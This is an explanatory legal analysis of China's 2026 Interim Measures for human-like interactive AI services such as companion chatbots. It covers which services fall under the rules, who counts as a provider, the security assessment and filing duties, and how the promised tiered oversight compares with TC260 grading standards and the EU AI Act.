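# Tiered oversight and security assessment filings under China's rules for human-like AI services

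## What the rules are and how they came into force

The Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like Interactive AI Services (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法) are China's national rules for AI services that imitate a person and carry on an emotional relationship with the user. Companion chatbots are the typical case. Five central government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) points out that China previously had no rules specifically for such services.

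Some of the rules concern the product itself. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and they may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Much of the rest is procedural. A provider, meaning the organisation or person that offers the service to the public in mainland China, must assess the safety of its own service and send a written report to a regulator. In Article 3, the agencies promise "inclusive and prudent" oversight, a stock phrase in Chinese policy for giving a new industry room to grow. They also promise tiered oversight, which varies by type of service and level of risk. Article 3 suggests that riskier services will face more paperwork, but this is hard to confirm from the text.

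### Companion and role-play services

In a companion service, the user talks by text or voice with a character that has a name, a temperament and usually some memory of earlier conversations. Role-play services are similar, but the user picks or writes the character and the scene. Several general chatbots also let users build such characters, called "agents" (智能体), and publish them for others. In the newspaper article *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (崔, 2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, attributes the attraction to long-term memory and a fixed role, which can produce a lasting emotional exchange and easily make the user feel that a real person is answering. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that when the final rules came out, a CAC official named four harms that concerned the regulator: damage to children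 and teenagers, weaker online information security, danger to users' health and personal safety, and deeper ethical problems. Chinese commentary on the rules discusses emotional dependence most, and Article 10 forbids providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

The figures on this dependence that Chinese media quote most come from a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center of more than 8,500 school pupils in seven provinces and municipalities. Over 60% had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them, according to *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds that more than 20% preferred to chat only with AI and did not want to talk with other people. These figures cover AI in general, so a pupil who complains about homework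 to an ordinary chatbot is counted the same as one with a virtual best friend. A single survey also cannot show whether the chatting causes the withdrawal or the other way round. Individual cases probably influenced the regulator more. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) says that media reports of extreme incidents had made the government quicker to regulate.

The government nevertheless wants these products. 董 and 汪 trace the policy to a 2017 national AI plan, which called for assistants that could interact emotionally, and to a 2025 State Council document that explicitly encourages companion-type applications. In Article 6 of the final rules, the agencies encourage providers to extend their services to childcare, company for the elderly and support for groups with special needs. The rules therefore promote the industry as well as restrain it, which partly explains why the agencies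 chose assessments and reports over a ban.

### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室) is the national internet regulator. It supervises online content, data handling and, since 2022, the use of recommendation algorithms. The same staff also serves, under a Party name, as the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The State Council, China's cabinet, gave the CAC authority over online content nationwide in 2014. The CAC has provincial and local offices below it, and most providers deal day to day with the provincial office, which receives and reviews their assessment reports.

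Four other agencies issued the final rules together with the CAC:

- the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans economic policy;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and the technology industry;
- the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police;
- the State Administration for Market Regulation, which deals with consumer protection, competition and product quality.

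Article 4 makes the CAC responsible for coordinating supervision nationally, while each of the other departments supervises within its own field. The same division applies at local level. The article also mentions the press and publication authorities, although they did not co-issue the order. Short English summaries tend to omit these details. Duball, for example, writes only that the CAC will oversee compliance and enforcement (*China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The CAC does lead, but the police or the MIIT may also contact a provider in trouble.

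### Where the rules rank in Chinese law

Chinese national legislation has three main levels below the constitution. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes (法律). The State Council issues administrative regulations (行政法规), which must not conflict with the statutes. Ministries and other central agencies issue departmental rules (部门规章), which must not conflict with either higher level. The human-like service rules are departmental rules. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, classified them this way in an interview for 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), and named the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law as the statutes that apply alongside them.

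Under the Legislation Law, the statute that governs lawmaking, a departmental rule must implement an existing statute or State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, an agency may not add to anyone's duties or reduce anyone's rights. The agencies therefore cite as their authority, in Article 1, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online. Five agencies are named on the order because, when a subject falls within the powers of several departments, the Legislation Law requires them either to ask the State Council to regulate it or to make a joint rule.

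The rules' rank also limits their penalties. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a departmental rule can create fines only up to a ceiling set by the State Council. In a 2021 notice, the State Council set that ceiling at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a breach endangers life and health and has harmful consequences. The maximum fines in the human-like service rules match these two sums, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) converts to about US$15,000 and US$30,000. These fines are small for a large technology company, but they are weak evidence of how serious the agencies are, because higher fines would have needed the State Council's approval. Heavier penalties have to come from the statutes, so under Article 30 regulators look first to the statutes and State Council regulations.

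China has no general AI statute like the European Union's AI Act. 贾 and 龙 noted in January 2026 that, without one, the regulator had to rely on laws about data, networks and personal information. China's AI rules are departmental, and each covers one kind of service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) sets them out in order: recommendation algorithms in 2022, deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) in January 2023, generative AI in August 2023 and now human-like services. As Latham & Watkins stress, a companion app must meet the earlier rules as well as the newest ones, and much of the compliance work lies in fitting the sets together.

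Although the rules are titled "interim" (暂行), they have been fully binding since the day they took effect and have no expiry date. The word means that the agencies expect to revise the text as they gain experience, though they have not promised when. The 2023 rules on generative AI have the same word in their title, and providers still have to follow them three years later. "Interim" perhaps also fits the present rules in a looser sense, because much of the detail is still missing. On the day they came into force, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) that the authorities still had to refine the supervisory measures and get supporting standards written.

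### From draft to entry into force

The CAC wrote the draft alone and published it on 27 December 2025. It gave the public about four weeks, until 25 January 2026, to comment by e-mail or letter (国家互联网信息办公室 [CAC], 2025). The five agencies issued the final rules as Order No. 21 on 10 April 2026, less than eleven weeks after the comment deadline.

The number belongs to the CAC's own series of orders, in which the generative AI rules were No. 15. The preamble to that earlier order, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), illustrates how a joint rule is made. A CAC office meeting adopted the text on 23 May 2023, six other departments agreed to it, and it was published on 10 July under the names of all seven heads. The other departments thus agreed to a text the CAC had adopted, which fits the CAC's leading role in enforcement.

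The human-like service rules took effect on 15 July 2026, 96 days after publication. Providers of generative AI had only 36 days' notice of their rules in 2023. The longer notice was somewhat useful because companion apps might have to rebuild a lot, though some large platforms announced that they would switch off their user-made agents instead. The final text gives no further grace period to services already running on 15 July.

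Most of the early English coverage describes the draft, including the first news reports, such as LexisNexis' *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human-like interaction*, and later law firm notes, such as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) came out on 1 April, nine days before the final rules replaced the draft it explains. These sources were correct when they appeared and still turn up in searches, but the draft and the final rules differ on points that decide what a provider must do. Anyone who relies on a secondary source should therefore check which text it discusses.

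Sources from before 10 April 2026 cannot describe the final rules. If an undated source names only the CAC as author, it probably describes the draft. Article numbers are a better clue, because the duty to carry out a security assessment is in Article 21 of the draft but Article 22 of the final rules, where Article 21 covers complaints. The number of articles and the English title don't distinguish the two versions, since both have 32 articles and translators use "human-like" and "anthropomorphic" for both. Only the Chinese text has legal force. Readers of Japanese can also use a complete translation of the final rules by the Tokyo law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

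### The compliance chain

A provider must first decide whether its service falls under the rules, which cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction. If it does, the provider must carry out a security assessment at certain points, including when the service launches and when it passes a set number of users. The provider sends the report to the cyberspace office of the province where it is based, which shares the information with the other departments concerned. Separately, the provider enters its algorithm in the register that the CAC has kept since 2022, and the cyberspace authorities check the filing every year. The provincial office also reviews the assessment reports once a year, on paper. It can order a provider to redo an assessment that was not carried out properly, and can inspect the premises if necessary. App stores must check that an app has its assessment and filing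 in order, and must reject, flag, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. If a regulator finds a considerable safety risk, or an incident has already happened, the cyberspace authorities, the NDRC, the MIIT or the police can summon the head of the company and demand corrections. If the provider has broken the rules, they can also issue warnings, impose fines or order it to stop the service.

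These rules do not create a separate licence. The provider first assesses the safety of its own service, and under the ordinary timetable the provincial office may not read that assessment until months after people start using the service. App stores, however, must check the assessment before listing an app, so the first outsider to ask a small developer for it may well be a company such as Apple or Huawei.

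## Deciding whether a service is covered

The final rules give providers no procedure for asking a regulator in advance whether a service is covered. Article 2 covers a service only if the provider offers it to the public in mainland China, it simulates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and the interaction is both emotional and continuing. The requirement that the interaction be continuing is new in the final rules.

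Mayer Brown linked the draft's references to simulated personality and emotional interaction with "and/or", so that either might be enough for a service to be covered. The Chinese draft gives little support for this reading, because the CAC wrote both into a single description of one kind of service, with no "or" between them. *AI拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王, 洪 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the final rules from the law firm Han Kun, treats simulated personality, emotional interaction and continuity as elements of one definition.

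### From the draft to the final wording

Between December and April the agencies narrowed the definition, mainly by adding one word and a list of exclusions.

| | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The public in mainland China | The same |
| Object | Products or services | Services |
| What the AI simulates | Human character, thinking and communication style | A natural person's character, thinking and communication style |
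| Interaction | Emotional | Continuing and emotional |
| Examples of emotional interaction | None | Care, company, support |
| Exclusions | None listed, but other laws and regulations prevail where they differ | Customer service, knowledge Q&A, work assistants, learning and education, and research, if they involve no continuing emotional interaction |
| Definition of "provider" | In Article 30 | None |

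The added word is "continuing" (持续性). 段 and colleagues call it the key to the distinction. They say a single exchange with a customer service bot stays outside the rules, while long-term emotional company is a main target. A user who exchanges two lines with a character every morning for a year more plainly has a continuing relationship than one who talks to it through a single night and never comes back, but Article 2 sets no minimum number of days, sessions or messages.

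The rules exclude work assistants and educational services only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Services without that interaction wouldn't meet the definition anyway, so strictly speaking the exclusion removes nothing. It does settle whether purely factual or educational chat counts, a question 贾 and 龙, also of Han Kun, had raised about the draft. It may also help the developer of an office tool in an argument with an app store. But a developer can't avoid the rules by calling a companion a study assistant. Xinhua reported that the rules exclude task-oriented applications but left out the condition about emotional interaction.

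### Applying the four questions

It is usually easy to tell whether a service is offered to the public in China. Latham & Watkins think that services for internal use or for research and development would probably fall outside the rules, because they are not offered to the "public". Geopolitechs read the draft the same way in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* and added that it did not cover products aimed at overseas users. A Shanghai developer that sells its companion app only abroad would therefore have nothing to file under these rules. It is less clear whether they cover a trial with a few thousand invited users in China.

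Geopolitechs describes the simulated personality condition as targeting AI that "pretends to be a person". Almost every chatbot imitates a human way of communicating, so the condition narrows the rules' scope only if the service must also have something like a character. The wording favours that stricter reading, because the agencies joined character, thinking and communication style with "and". The change from "human" to "natural person" may have been only editorial, but it might help the maker of a virtual pet that purrs but doesn't talk argue that the service isn't covered.

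"Emotional interaction" causes the most trouble. 董 and 汪, legal scholars at Xiamen University, find the term too abstract even in the final rules. They contrast it with functional interaction, in which the user wants an answer from a government office or an explanation of a lesson. If regulators fail to separate the two, they argue, low-risk services will bear unnecessary costs and regulators will have less time for the services that foster dependence. They suggest looking at four factors:

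- whether the system keeps up a series of exchanges with the same user, as opposed to answering a single request;
- whether it responds differently to that user because of the user's history or preferences;
- whether its responses go beyond the task into comfort, company or maintaining the relationship;
- whether its main purpose is something other than completing a task.

A service does not need to show all four factors. They resemble the criteria in the New York State law on AI companions, which 董 and 汪 describe as personalised memory, unprompted emotional engagement and sustained dialogue.

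These factors leave open whether to judge a service by what its maker designed it for or by how people use it. 董 and 汪 lean towards design. They would rewrite Article 2 to cover services whose main function or feature is to build, maintain or strengthen a continuing emotional relationship. The present article has no "main function" test, and the agencies worded the exclusions with the phrase "not involving" (不涉及), so the exclusions seem to depend on what actually happens between the service and its users. Under a test based on use, a provider has to study its users' conversations to learn whether the rules apply to it at all. But a company can avoid a test based on design by never advertising companionship, however attached its users become.

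### Clear cases and hard cases

Some services are easy to classify. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* places emotional companionship, AI companions and role-play dialogue within the draft's scope, and the final definition still covers them if the interaction is ongoing. The same is true of the romantic partners and re-creations of dead relatives that Fortune (2026) describes among Chinese companion products. A bot that offers emotional support to anxious users is also covered, and if it amounts to a health service, Article 31 requires it to meet the health authorities' rules as well. Speech-to-text tools and image generators are clearly not covered.

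A general chatbot with a memory and a warm tone is the hardest case. It is also an important one, since Doubao, ByteDance's general assistant, had 382 million monthly active users in May 2026, according to The Next Web. Singer and Sheehan (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, described the draft as aimed at harms from both companions and chatbots, whereas Geopolitechs thought it unclear whether a general chatbot qualified. The final text seems to exclude such a chatbot in its ordinary use, since much of that use is knowledge Q&A or help with work. But a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and asks about it a week later meets at least three of 董 and 汪's factors. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* gives the example of a writing assistant that becomes a confidant, and finds no clear way to classify it under the rules. China's largest platforms kept their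 general assistants running and removed the custom characters. This shows what the companies expect regulators to tolerate, but a regulator's decision would be stronger evidence.

User-made characters inside a general assistant are easier to classify in law than in practice. If the character is a girlfriend who remembers yesterday's conversation, the rules apply, even when the surrounding app is mainly a work tool. Article 22 supports this reading because it requires an assessment when a provider adds human-like functions as well as when it launches a whole service. A character that only writes advertising copy should fall under the exclusion for work assistants. But the platform has to tell the two apart, and ByteDance said in 2024 that users had built more than 8 million characters on Doubao. *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* (2026), a blog post, argues that a platform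 can review a character's description but cannot foresee every conversation. A character described as a study partner may, for example, start acting as a companion after thirty exchanges.

Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao all withdrew user-made characters between 30 June and 15 July. The Next Web (2026) lists tutors and assistants among the kinds that users could build on Doubao and Qwen, so the removals went further than the text seems to require and don't show that the rules cover every tutor. According to the same blog post, these collections of characters had never made money. If so, the platforms gave up little by removing them all. ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026). This puts the plainly covered service in one place and gives Doubao a better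 claim to be a tool.

Article 2 does not mention games. A shopkeeper in a fantasy game who talks only about swords and prices probably fails the emotional condition, even if a language model writes the lines. A romance game in which an AI-driven partner remembers the player and asks about the player's day probably meets all four conditions. It is not yet settled whether the article covers the travelling companions in many role-playing games, who comfort and flirt as part of the plot. 董 and 汪 propose an exclusion, based on California's companion chatbot law, for game characters whose conversation keeps to the plot, gameplay and setting and avoids high-risk subjects such as mental health and self-harm. This would help with the shopkeeper but less with the travelling companions, because a plot may well include grief or despair.

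It is also unclear whether the rules cover a tutoring bot that comforts pupils, though the extremes are clear. Saying "Don't worry, try the next one" is part of teaching. A tutor that asks every evening whether the pupil's parents are still quarrelling is providing continuing emotional support, so the education exclusion no longer applies. Geopolitechs thought that, under the draft, the answer would depend on the purpose of the interaction, the design and the depth of the relationship. Just Security, citing a Beijing Daily investigation, reports that the mode for minors on ByteDance's Maoxiang leaves only four characters, all of them teachers or homework helpers. ByteDance evidently considers tutors acceptable for children, but this is weak evidence at most that they fall outside the rules, since Article 14 allows minors to use human-like services other than virtual intimate relationships,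 with a guardian's consent if they are under 14. Even 董 and 汪's redrafted article would not settle the question, because it includes simulated teacher-pupil relationships but excludes the explanation of educational knowledge.

Most companion toys are clearly covered. A plush rabbit that has a name and a personality, remembers the child and offers comfort provides the same service as an app, and 段 and colleagues give children's companion toys as the typical example of a robot with emotional interaction. They add that one product can fall under several sets of rules, so the rabbit's maker must also consider physical safety and what the microphone records at home. The agencies dropped "products" from Article 2, but this probably changes little for a toy that sends speech to a server and plays back the answer. The maker of a toy that runs its model entirely on its own chip, with no connection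 after the sale, would have a somewhat better argument that it sells a product and does not provide a service.

### Who counts as the provider

In many companion apps, the developer sends the user's message to another company's model through a programming interface (API) and shows the user the reply. Article 30 of the CAC's draft defined the provider as the organisation or individual that uses AI technology to provide human-like interactive services. This did little to distinguish between the two companies, and the final rules don't define "provider". SESEC read the draft's provider as an entity that both develops a service and makes it available, but the Chinese definition requires only that it provide the service.

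On the most natural reading of the final text, the company running the app is the provider. It offers the service to the public, and only it can sign the user agreement, collect an emergency contact or show the two-hour reminder. 董 and 汪 see a complication in Article 11, whose training-data duties might also be aimed at the model's maker. But those duties apply to a provider when it trains or fine-tunes a model, so the article can equally be read as not applying to an app developer that does neither. Article 23 still requires the developer to evaluate how the training data was handled as part of its assessment, and it may know very little about that. In practice it will need to get the information from its supplier, preferably under the contract.

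Other Chinese rules divide the roles more carefully. 解, 任 and 周 explain that the deep synthesis rules distinguish service providers from technical supporters, and that both must file their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion. In the generative AI rules, the agencies expressly counted anyone who supplies a service through an API as a provider. The draft rules on digital virtual humans name four responsible parties, including the service's users. The user category would be relevant to people who publish characters on someone else's platform, whose position under the present rules is unclear.

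董 and 汪 propose a similar division. A direct provider, which uses a model with authorisation and offers the service to users, would be responsible for user protection, monitoring and emergency response. An indirect provider, which supplies the model, interface, training data processing or other key technology, would have duties concerning lawful training data, technical flaws and support for the direct provider's compliance. Its liability would depend on what it knew and could control. A general-model supplier unaware of the companion app would have only basic safety duties. A supplier that knew or should have known about the app, and kept supplying it without reasonable restrictions, would be liable to the extent of its fault. 董 and 汪 would also require suppliers to forbid emotional manipulation in their terms, watch for high-risk use of the API and cut off seriously dangerous apps.

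The division is attractive because each company would answer for the part it controls. The knowledge test is harder to defend. A supplier with thousands of business customers might learn that one of them runs a companion only by examining the traffic, which means reading some of the most private conversations people have with software. A supplier that prefers not to look could plead ignorance until a regulator showed that it should have known. The API duties also fit badly with open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and the maker cannot monitor traffic or withdraw access. The proposed definition of a direct provider, read literally, also excludes a company that uses a model without authorisation, even though regulators would want to hold such a company responsible. That gap is easy to fix, but the problem with the knowledge test would remain after any redrafting.

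### Providers outside China

Lawyers differ on whether the rules bind a foreign company with users in mainland China. 贾 and 龙 noted that the CAC had not limited the draft to Chinese entities, and that one could read its wording to include services offered into the country from abroad. Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the final rules extend to offshore providers, mainly because the generative AI rules expressly apply to foreign providers and the new rules do not mention them.

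Both versions of the text refer to services offered to the public within China, and neither limits where the provider may be, so a change in the text doesn't explain the difference between the two views. The filing procedure gives Latham & Watkins' reading some further support, because a company with no presence in China has no home province whose cyberspace office could receive its report. But the phrase about the public within China refers to where the users are. It also appears in the generative AI rules, where a separate article lets the CAC call for technical measures against foreign services that break the law. That article could be evidence either that the phrase already included foreign services or that the agencies had to mention them separately. Latham & Watkins' reading seems somewhat more likely, but a foreign company would be unwise to rely on it alone.

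Article 2 doesn't say whether the rules cover foreign providers, but this may matter less than it appears. A foreign companion app that generates text for people in mainland China already falls under the generative AI rules. A mainland app store may also refuse the app for lack of an assessment, however Article 2 is read. If a foreign group runs the service through a Chinese subsidiary, the subsidiary is the provider and has to file like any other.

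## Working out how strictly a service is supervised

A provider can't look up an official risk grade for its service. The agencies promise tiered oversight in Article 3, but neither the draft nor the final rules define risk levels or a grading method. Providers' duties do vary with their size, users and subject, but they have to find these differences in about ten articles.

### The wording of Article 3

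The phrase in Article 3 is 包容审慎和分类分级监管. The last two characters, 监管, mean "supervision", and the rest describes what kind. Translators usually render 包容 as "inclusive", but here it means "tolerant", in that regulators let a new kind of business operate before they fully understand it. 审慎 means "prudent", in that they keep watching and step in if the business turns out to be dangerous.

董 and 汪 explain that the phrase began as a policy for new industries and business models and is now a standard principle for the digital economy and AI. The State Council wrote it into its Regulation on Optimising the Business Environment, in force since 2020, which tells departments to leave new industries room to develop while ensuring quality and safety. Departments may not simply ban such an industry or leave it unsupervised. The phrase is therefore a fairly clear sign that the government does not intend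 to ban companion services outright. It is much less help to an individual provider because it does not exempt providers from any particular duty.

董 and 汪 take "inclusive and prudent" to mean two things. Regulators should narrow the gap between what they know and what companies know, for example through the testing platform, or sandbox, in Article 28. They should also regulate in proportion, avoiding duties that don't reflect how the technology works while keeping high-risk uses under control. If that is correct, a regulator needs some way of telling high risk from low to be prudent.

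分类 means sorting things into categories, and 分级 means ranking them by grade. A romance app and a companion toy belong to different categories, but the grade is supposed to show which is more dangerous. Within the same category, a romance app with ten million users and no age check might be graded above one with a few thousand adult users. The Data Security Law, which the agencies cite as part of their authority, applies the same two words to data and names "important data" and "core data" as levels with stricter protection. The human-like service rules don't name any similar levels.

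Article 3 of the 2023 generative AI rules already applies the same phrase to generative AI services, and the government's official questions and answers on those rules presented it as part of the main principle. The CAC kept the phrase in the draft of the human-like service rules but added different language around it, about "healthy development" and preventing abuse and loss of control. In the final rules, the agencies went back to the 2023 formula, which gives development and security equal weight and combines innovation with law-based governance. They also replaced the warning about abuse with a hope that the services will be a force for good. The final wording is friendlier to the industry but does not change any duties.

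In Article 16 of the 2023 rules, the government said that the responsible departments would write tiered rules or guidelines for generative AI. The human-like service rules contain no such commitment, only a general statement in Article 6 that the state will promote related standards. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are the most specific of the three on tiering. Their Article 23 lists factors for grading providers, including the number of users, the type of content, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm intervenes in people's behaviour. The last factor would suit companion services well.

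### Differences in treatment

The agencies treat services and users differently through individual duties that apply only in certain situations. The table lists the main ones.

| What makes the difference | What it adds in the final rules | What the draft provided |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing emotional interaction | The whole set of duties; services without it have none of them | Emotional interaction was enough |
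| 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | A security assessment and a report to the provincial cyberspace office | The same |
| Users under 18 | No virtual partners or relatives; a minors' mode with guardian controls; measures to identify minors; audits of how the provider handles their data | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent; yearly audits |
| Users under 14 | A guardian's consent to the service and to the use of personal information | No separate age limit |
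| Older users | Guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings, prompt replies to questions and requests for help | Help with naming an emergency contact; no imitation of the user's relatives |
| Signs of excessive dependence | A pop-up or similar reminder that the replies come from an AI | A similar reminder, and intervention in cases of addiction |
| Extreme emotion | Calming replies and encouragement to seek help | "Necessary measures" to intervene |
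| Clear danger to life, or major financial loss | Active help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | A human takes over the conversation if the user states an intention of suicide or self-harm |
| Health, finance and similar fields | Compliance with the sector regulator's rules as well | The same, with law also named |
| Possible risk to national security or the public interest | A security assessment and a report | The same, also for risks to individual rights or missing safeguards |

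Many of these differences depend on who the user is or what is happening to that user, and the service itself never receives a grade. One app may have to treat a 13-year-old, a 40-year-old and a 75-year-old differently, and treat the 40-year-old differently again if the conversation turns to suicide. The duties are also cumulative, so an AI companion for older people that gives advice on savings needs the warnings for older users and has to meet the financial regulator's rules.

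Article 13, on users in distress, comes closest to setting a scale of severity. 辛 (2026), comparing Chinese and American policy in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, reads the CAC's draft as requiring a stepped response. If a user showed extreme emotion or addiction, the provider had to intervene appropriately. If there were signs of a serious threat to life, health or property, it had to send prepared calming messages and offer professional help. If the user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over and the provider had to contact the guardian or emergency contact.

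The agencies kept the steps but rearranged them. In the final version, providers must respond to extreme emotion with calming messages, and to clear danger to life with active help and a call to the contact person. Major financial loss has moved up to the same level as danger to life, so an older user who is about to send savings to a fraudster now gets as serious a response as a user who threatens self-harm. The article no longer explicitly requires a human to take over. Because these steps grade the user's condition at a given moment rather than the service, a provider has to be ready for all of them however few users it has.

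The final rules are stricter than the draft for minors and in some ways looser for older people. Under the draft, a minor could use a companion with a guardian's explicit consent, but the agencies have now banned virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18. For older users, they dropped the ban on imitating relatives, so a service may now offer an older user a virtual daughter. 段 and colleagues describe the treatment of older people as encouragement combined with restraint, since the agencies also want companies to develop companions for them. The draft required emergency contacts at registration only for minors and older users. Under Article 12 of the final rules, providers are to ask users in general for their age, a guardian or emergency contact, and other necessary information.

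The number of users affects a provider's duties less than the thresholds suggest, because the provider must also carry out an assessment when it launches the service. A text companion for adults with 20,000 monthly users already has to assess its safety, remind people of the time every two hours, let them leave easily and respond to a crisis. If it grows to two million users, the thresholds trigger another assessment. Article 9 also requires content-moderation staff and technology to suit the service's type, scale and users, but sets no ratio. Admitting 15-year-olds would change the product far more, even at its original size, because the provider would have to keep romantic characters away from them, build a minors' mode, give guardians controls and find a way to recognise children who lie about their age.

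The entry for health and finance differs because the extra strictness comes from other regulators. Article 31 gives no threshold for what counts as a health service, so a companion that reminds a user to take blood-pressure tablets may or may not be providing one. The final text no longer names law as an example, but the list is open-ended, so a bot that drafts divorce papers could still fall under it.

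The rules use two adjectives that look like grades of risk. Article 24 requires a provider that finds a "major" (重大) safety risk to limit functions or suspend the service, while under Article 29 a "considerable" (较大) risk is enough for regulators to summon the provider's head. Chinese emergency law ranks accidents with the same adjectives, and major is worse than considerable. But these rules don't define either word or place the two on a scale, so a provider can't tell from the text when a considerable risk becomes a major one.

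### Standards that grade AI applications

Proper scales exist outside the rules. The most important come from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the CAC and writes many of China's AI standards. In September 2024 TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework that mainly sorted risks by type. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasted the framework with the European approach because it categorised risks but did not attach requirements to levels of risk.

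Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, added risk grades. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the framework grades risk by where an application is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Two of them have the same names as the risks in Articles 24 and 29 of the rules. However, the rules do not mention the framework, and the shared names are weak evidence that the agencies had its scale in mind.

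Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is not binding. Its drafters wanted regulators in each sector to adapt the grading to their own field. They also discussed emotional dependence on human-like AI, three months before the CAC published its draft rules on that subject. The CAC could have used the framework's five levels in its draft but did not.

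Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. The draft came out on 15 July 2026, the day the human-like service rules took effect. Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gives the draft's Chinese title as 人工智能应用安全分类分级方法, which uses the same two words, 分类 and 分级, as Article 3.

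China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026) explains how applications are graded. A developer or operator first classifies the application by its setting (such as health care or education), its task (such as generating content or supporting decisions) and its capability and autonomy. It then grades the application on five levels, from low to extraordinarily major, by how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. The strictest result decides the overall level. An appendix lists risks in five areas: computer systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

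The strictest-result rule would probably matter a great deal to companion services. Suppose an app stores its data safely, controls no machinery and produces no illegal content, but many of its users become dependent on it. It might score low on computer systems, information and the physical world, yet receive a high overall grade because of its effect on users' minds. Averaging the scores would hide this problem. Estimating how likely and how serious dependence is would still be difficult, and two honest assessors could easily disagree.

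The draft standard doesn't bind anyone yet. China Briefing says national standards of this type are normally recommended, not mandatory, although regulators often use them as a benchmark when they check compliance with binding law. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the 14-month comment period unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* has the same date. A 60-day comment period, which is normal for a Chinese national standard, would have ended on 13 September 2026, so the year may be a mistake. A provider can use the draft to organise its thinking, but regulators don't have to accept a grade it claims under the draft.

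Two other documents issued in May 2026 are not grading rules, though they are easy to mistake for them. One is TC260's ethics guidelines for AI applications, which the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a "principle-based and reference technical document". The other is a policy document from the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT, their opinions on AI agents (智能体), which sets no grade for companion services. Here the Chinese term means software such as phone assistants that act on a person's behalf, not user-made characters. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official says the opinions respond to the risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control, and does not mention emotional dependence.

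One set of rules in force singles out some AI work as high-risk. In April 2026 ten departments issued measures on ethics review, with a list of research and development that needs a second review by outside experts. 段 and colleagues think human-like AI may well come under this list, particularly companion robots, because one entry covers systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect people's emotions. The list only separates work that needs expert review from work that doesn't, with no levels in between, and it applies more to the development of a system than to the daily supervision of a service.

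### The European Union's risk classes

The EU AI Act itself sets out four classes of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans uses with unacceptable risk, imposes extensive duties on high-risk systems, and mainly requires transparency for limited-risk ones. A company can therefore look for its product in the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses to find out which rules apply.

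Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a companion service can tell which risk class it is in, but it may have few duties to its users. Unless the service manipulates people in a way the Act prohibits, or has a use on the high-risk list, its main duty is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. 段 and colleagues reported in April 2026 that members of the European Parliament wanted to add AI companions to the high-risk class explicitly. China has no risk classes, so a provider there can't use one to tell how strictly it will be supervised, but every covered provider has to watch for dependence and act in a crisis.

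董 and 汪 note that the EU AI Act places emotion recognition under stricter control and forbids it in some settings. These rules do not cover a text companion that guesses a user's mood from typed words, because the Act defines emotion recognition by the use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. 董 and 汪 do not want China to restrict all emotional AI. They prefer the Act's broader idea of vulnerability, which includes disability and social or economic circumstances as well as age.

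### Matching the user to the service

董 and 汪 approve of the principle in Article 3 but criticise the agencies for not developing it fully or clearly in the rest of the rules. They warn that tiered oversight could become a formality without sensible criteria. If the criteria are too abstract, regulators can't tell one service's risks from another's, and if the criteria leave out important factors, the grades will be wrong when circumstances change.

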